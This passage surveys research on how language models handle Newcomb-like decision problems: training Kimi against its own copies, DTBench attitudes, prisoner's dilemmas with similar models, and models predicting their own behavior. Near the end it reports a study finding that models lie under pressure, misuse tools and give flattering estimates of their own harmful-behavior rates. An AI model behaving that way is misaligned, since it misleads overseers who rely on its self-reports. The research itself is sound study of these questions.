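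An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that standard learning algorithms in Newcomb's problem arrive at the "maximum expected utility solution", which usually means taking one box. This is compatible with the theorem if the experiment's predictor tracked acts instead of policies.

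Some agents never settle on a policy. Suppose Death knows Carl's policy in Death in Damascus, and both cities are equally good for Carl. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always favors the act with the higher estimate can't follow that policy, so it keeps changing its favorite. An agent whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates may settle on a suitable mixture, and in simulations of a related problem it reliably did so if it became decisive slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's policy, with losses ten times as large as wins. The agents kept cycling, although there is no proof that they must. A learner with a private seed would face a similar difficulty in the Adversarial Offer.

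One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work found that learners that do this converge on the choice with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to small Newcomb-like problems, using an agent that plans for the worst case.

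### Training a language model against its copies

Developers usually train language models by adjusting the probabilities of whole replies, and Bell and colleagues' theorems don't cover such methods. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment with one of these methods on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model plays a prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

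The training software generated 16 replies to each prompt, scored each by its average result against the others, and made those above the group's average more likely. If a share c of the other replies cooperate, cooperating earns 2c − 1 points and defecting earns 2c. Defecting is therefore always 1 point better, although replies score higher when all cooperate than when all defect. As with the referee with a new seed, the instances share weights and a prompt but not their random draws, so a reply that defects can earn points against replies that cooperate.

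In a reply from the start of training, Kimi decides to cooperate because an identical model reading the same text will give the same answer. It also considers that different random seeds could make the other instance independent, in which case defecting might be safer.

Training moved the model towards defecting and changed its stated views. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* cautions that the setup was deliberately simple and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training. Still, it shows that a developer can push a model towards CDT just by choosing how training scores copies against each other.

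### What language models answer

The 130 questions come from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. He and his co-authors published their first results in December 2024. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models that reasoned better about decision theory, or scored higher on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box.

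According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

Newer models get almost all the questions with correct answers right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Claude Fable 5. If such a model takes the losing side of a bet, it probably isn't because it can't follow the argument. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), more capable models still had attitudes more favorable to EDT.

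An answer that agrees with EDT usually agrees with FDT too, so the attitude questions are weak evidence of which theory a model follows. Among the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports 13 where EDT and FDT give the same answer and 2 where they differ. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked directly, each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. Even those answers don't determine which bet the models would take on their own weights, because what FDT recommends there depends on what the agent imagines changing.

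The answers may not come from applying a theory at all. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes informal tests of seven models from early 2026. All seven chose one box in Newcomb's problem, and the six that answered the smoking lesion question chose to smoke, as FDT recommends. The author then reduced the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation becomes

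One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Taking one box is now better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 did the same calculation as DeepSeek and got the same result, but still chose one box, a choice that neither EDT nor FDT supports on those numbers. These results come from a few conversations rather than a proper experiment, and the author found that small changes in wording altered the models' confidence.

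### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested a case closer to the bet on an earlier run. They told nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring below 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning, as a CDT agent would, that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which is hard to explain with any of the three theories.

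The models that cooperated generally justified cooperating by their own payoff rather than the group's. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an EDT agent would treat a match rate in the log bet. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

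When the models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. In the log bet, a model that overrates the similarity may take Bet 2 and lose $10 if a different program wrote the log.

None of these tests offers a model a bet on its own code, weights or past state. The published descriptions of DTBench mention predictions of a model's behavior and encounters with near copies, but no such bet. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) considers environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do, much as the seller of the two boxes does. It uses them to measure self-reflection, not to offer bets on the agent's stored files. How a trained model would choose in the sealed bet must therefore be inferred from its behavior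 in related problems.

### Whether a model can predict its own bet

A CDT agent that can decline the sealed bet does so once its credence in P falls below 1/11, so it keeps its dollar if it can foresee its own choice.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own answers. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would favor the wealthier option. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

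Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, it was right 49.4% of the time on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

To test whether the models had private information about themselves, the team trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. After further training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although the team had not trained it to predict the new behavior.

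Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes its answer and then derives the property from it. This avoids the regress that stops a program from simulating itself, because the model is predicting its reply to a different, shorter prompt. But the model can do only a limited amount of computation this way, and the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of their own movie reviews. A model might therefore predict a one-word choice between the bets, but probably not one it would reach after pages of reasoning.

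Models also had no private advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Suppose a CDT agent predicts its own bets as accurately as Llama did here, and it predicts that it will take Bet 1. If that prediction is its only evidence, its credence in P is 0.255, and it values Bet 1 at 11 × 0.255 − 1 = $1.81. It accepts the bet and loses $1. It would decline only if its predictions were right more than 10/11 of the time.

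Later work questions whether models have private access to facts about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments on this question. In one, models predicted other models better the more similar the two were, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. In another, Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable decision rules they would use, and all the models did only slightly better than chance. This result is discouraging for a model betting on a similar question about itself.

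Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test. They measured how often 12 models did such things as cave in to pushback, misuse tools or lie under pressure, across nine sets of evaluations, and asked the models to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behavior, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and spacing and 0 no relation:

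| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself thus mostly reflected a theory of how AI systems behave. The newest models in the study had a better theory but no clear advantage in predicting themselves. The models also gave flattering estimates of themselves, putting their own rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Training a model on its own record improved its predictions of the behavior in question but also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved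 before the training.

These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues, who found an advantage in self-prediction after heavy training and for short answers. But an ordinary model's credence in P would probably be a guess about what AI models usually do. If it thinks most of them take Bet 2, and it chooses like a CDT agent, it will have a high credence in P and take Bet 1. A bookmaker with records of other models' choices might predict the model better than it can predict itself, even without seeing its code.

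One advantage of poor self-knowledge is that it keeps an EDT agent from betting against its own processor. The agent makes that bet only if it puts the chance of being wrong about how it will answer below about nine in a million, and no model in these experiments is close to that certain.

### Stated choices and paid choices

The DTBench answers and the prisoner's dilemma choices are responses to descriptions of decision problems. A model can recommend Bet 2 when discussing Ahmed's case and still take Bet 1 when it is offered the bets while managing someone's budget. Blandfort and Pawar's results are a reason not to treat a model's recommendation as a prediction of what it will do.

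Even the view a model states can depend on how the question is worded. After its training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin is irrational, up from none before. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many users favor cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, it still answered no every time.

What makes a bet real is also less clear for a program than for a person. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the program's later behavior regardless of what the program believes about it. A deployed language model usually learns nothing from a payment, and the payment matters to it only if it helps the model achieve a goal. A referee could therefore give the model a task with a budget, then add winnings to the budget and subtract losses.

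With an open model on repeatable software, the referee could then compare the model's stated choices with its actual ones. In one set of runs, the referee would ask which bet the model would take. In another, the referee would offer the bets and settle the model's choice by rerunning the sealed snapshot. The two sets have to be separate conversations, because a question about the bet would become part of the input to the choice. The referee should also repeat both sets with many seeds, because a model that takes Bet 2 in 60% of runs has no single actual choice to compare with its stated one.
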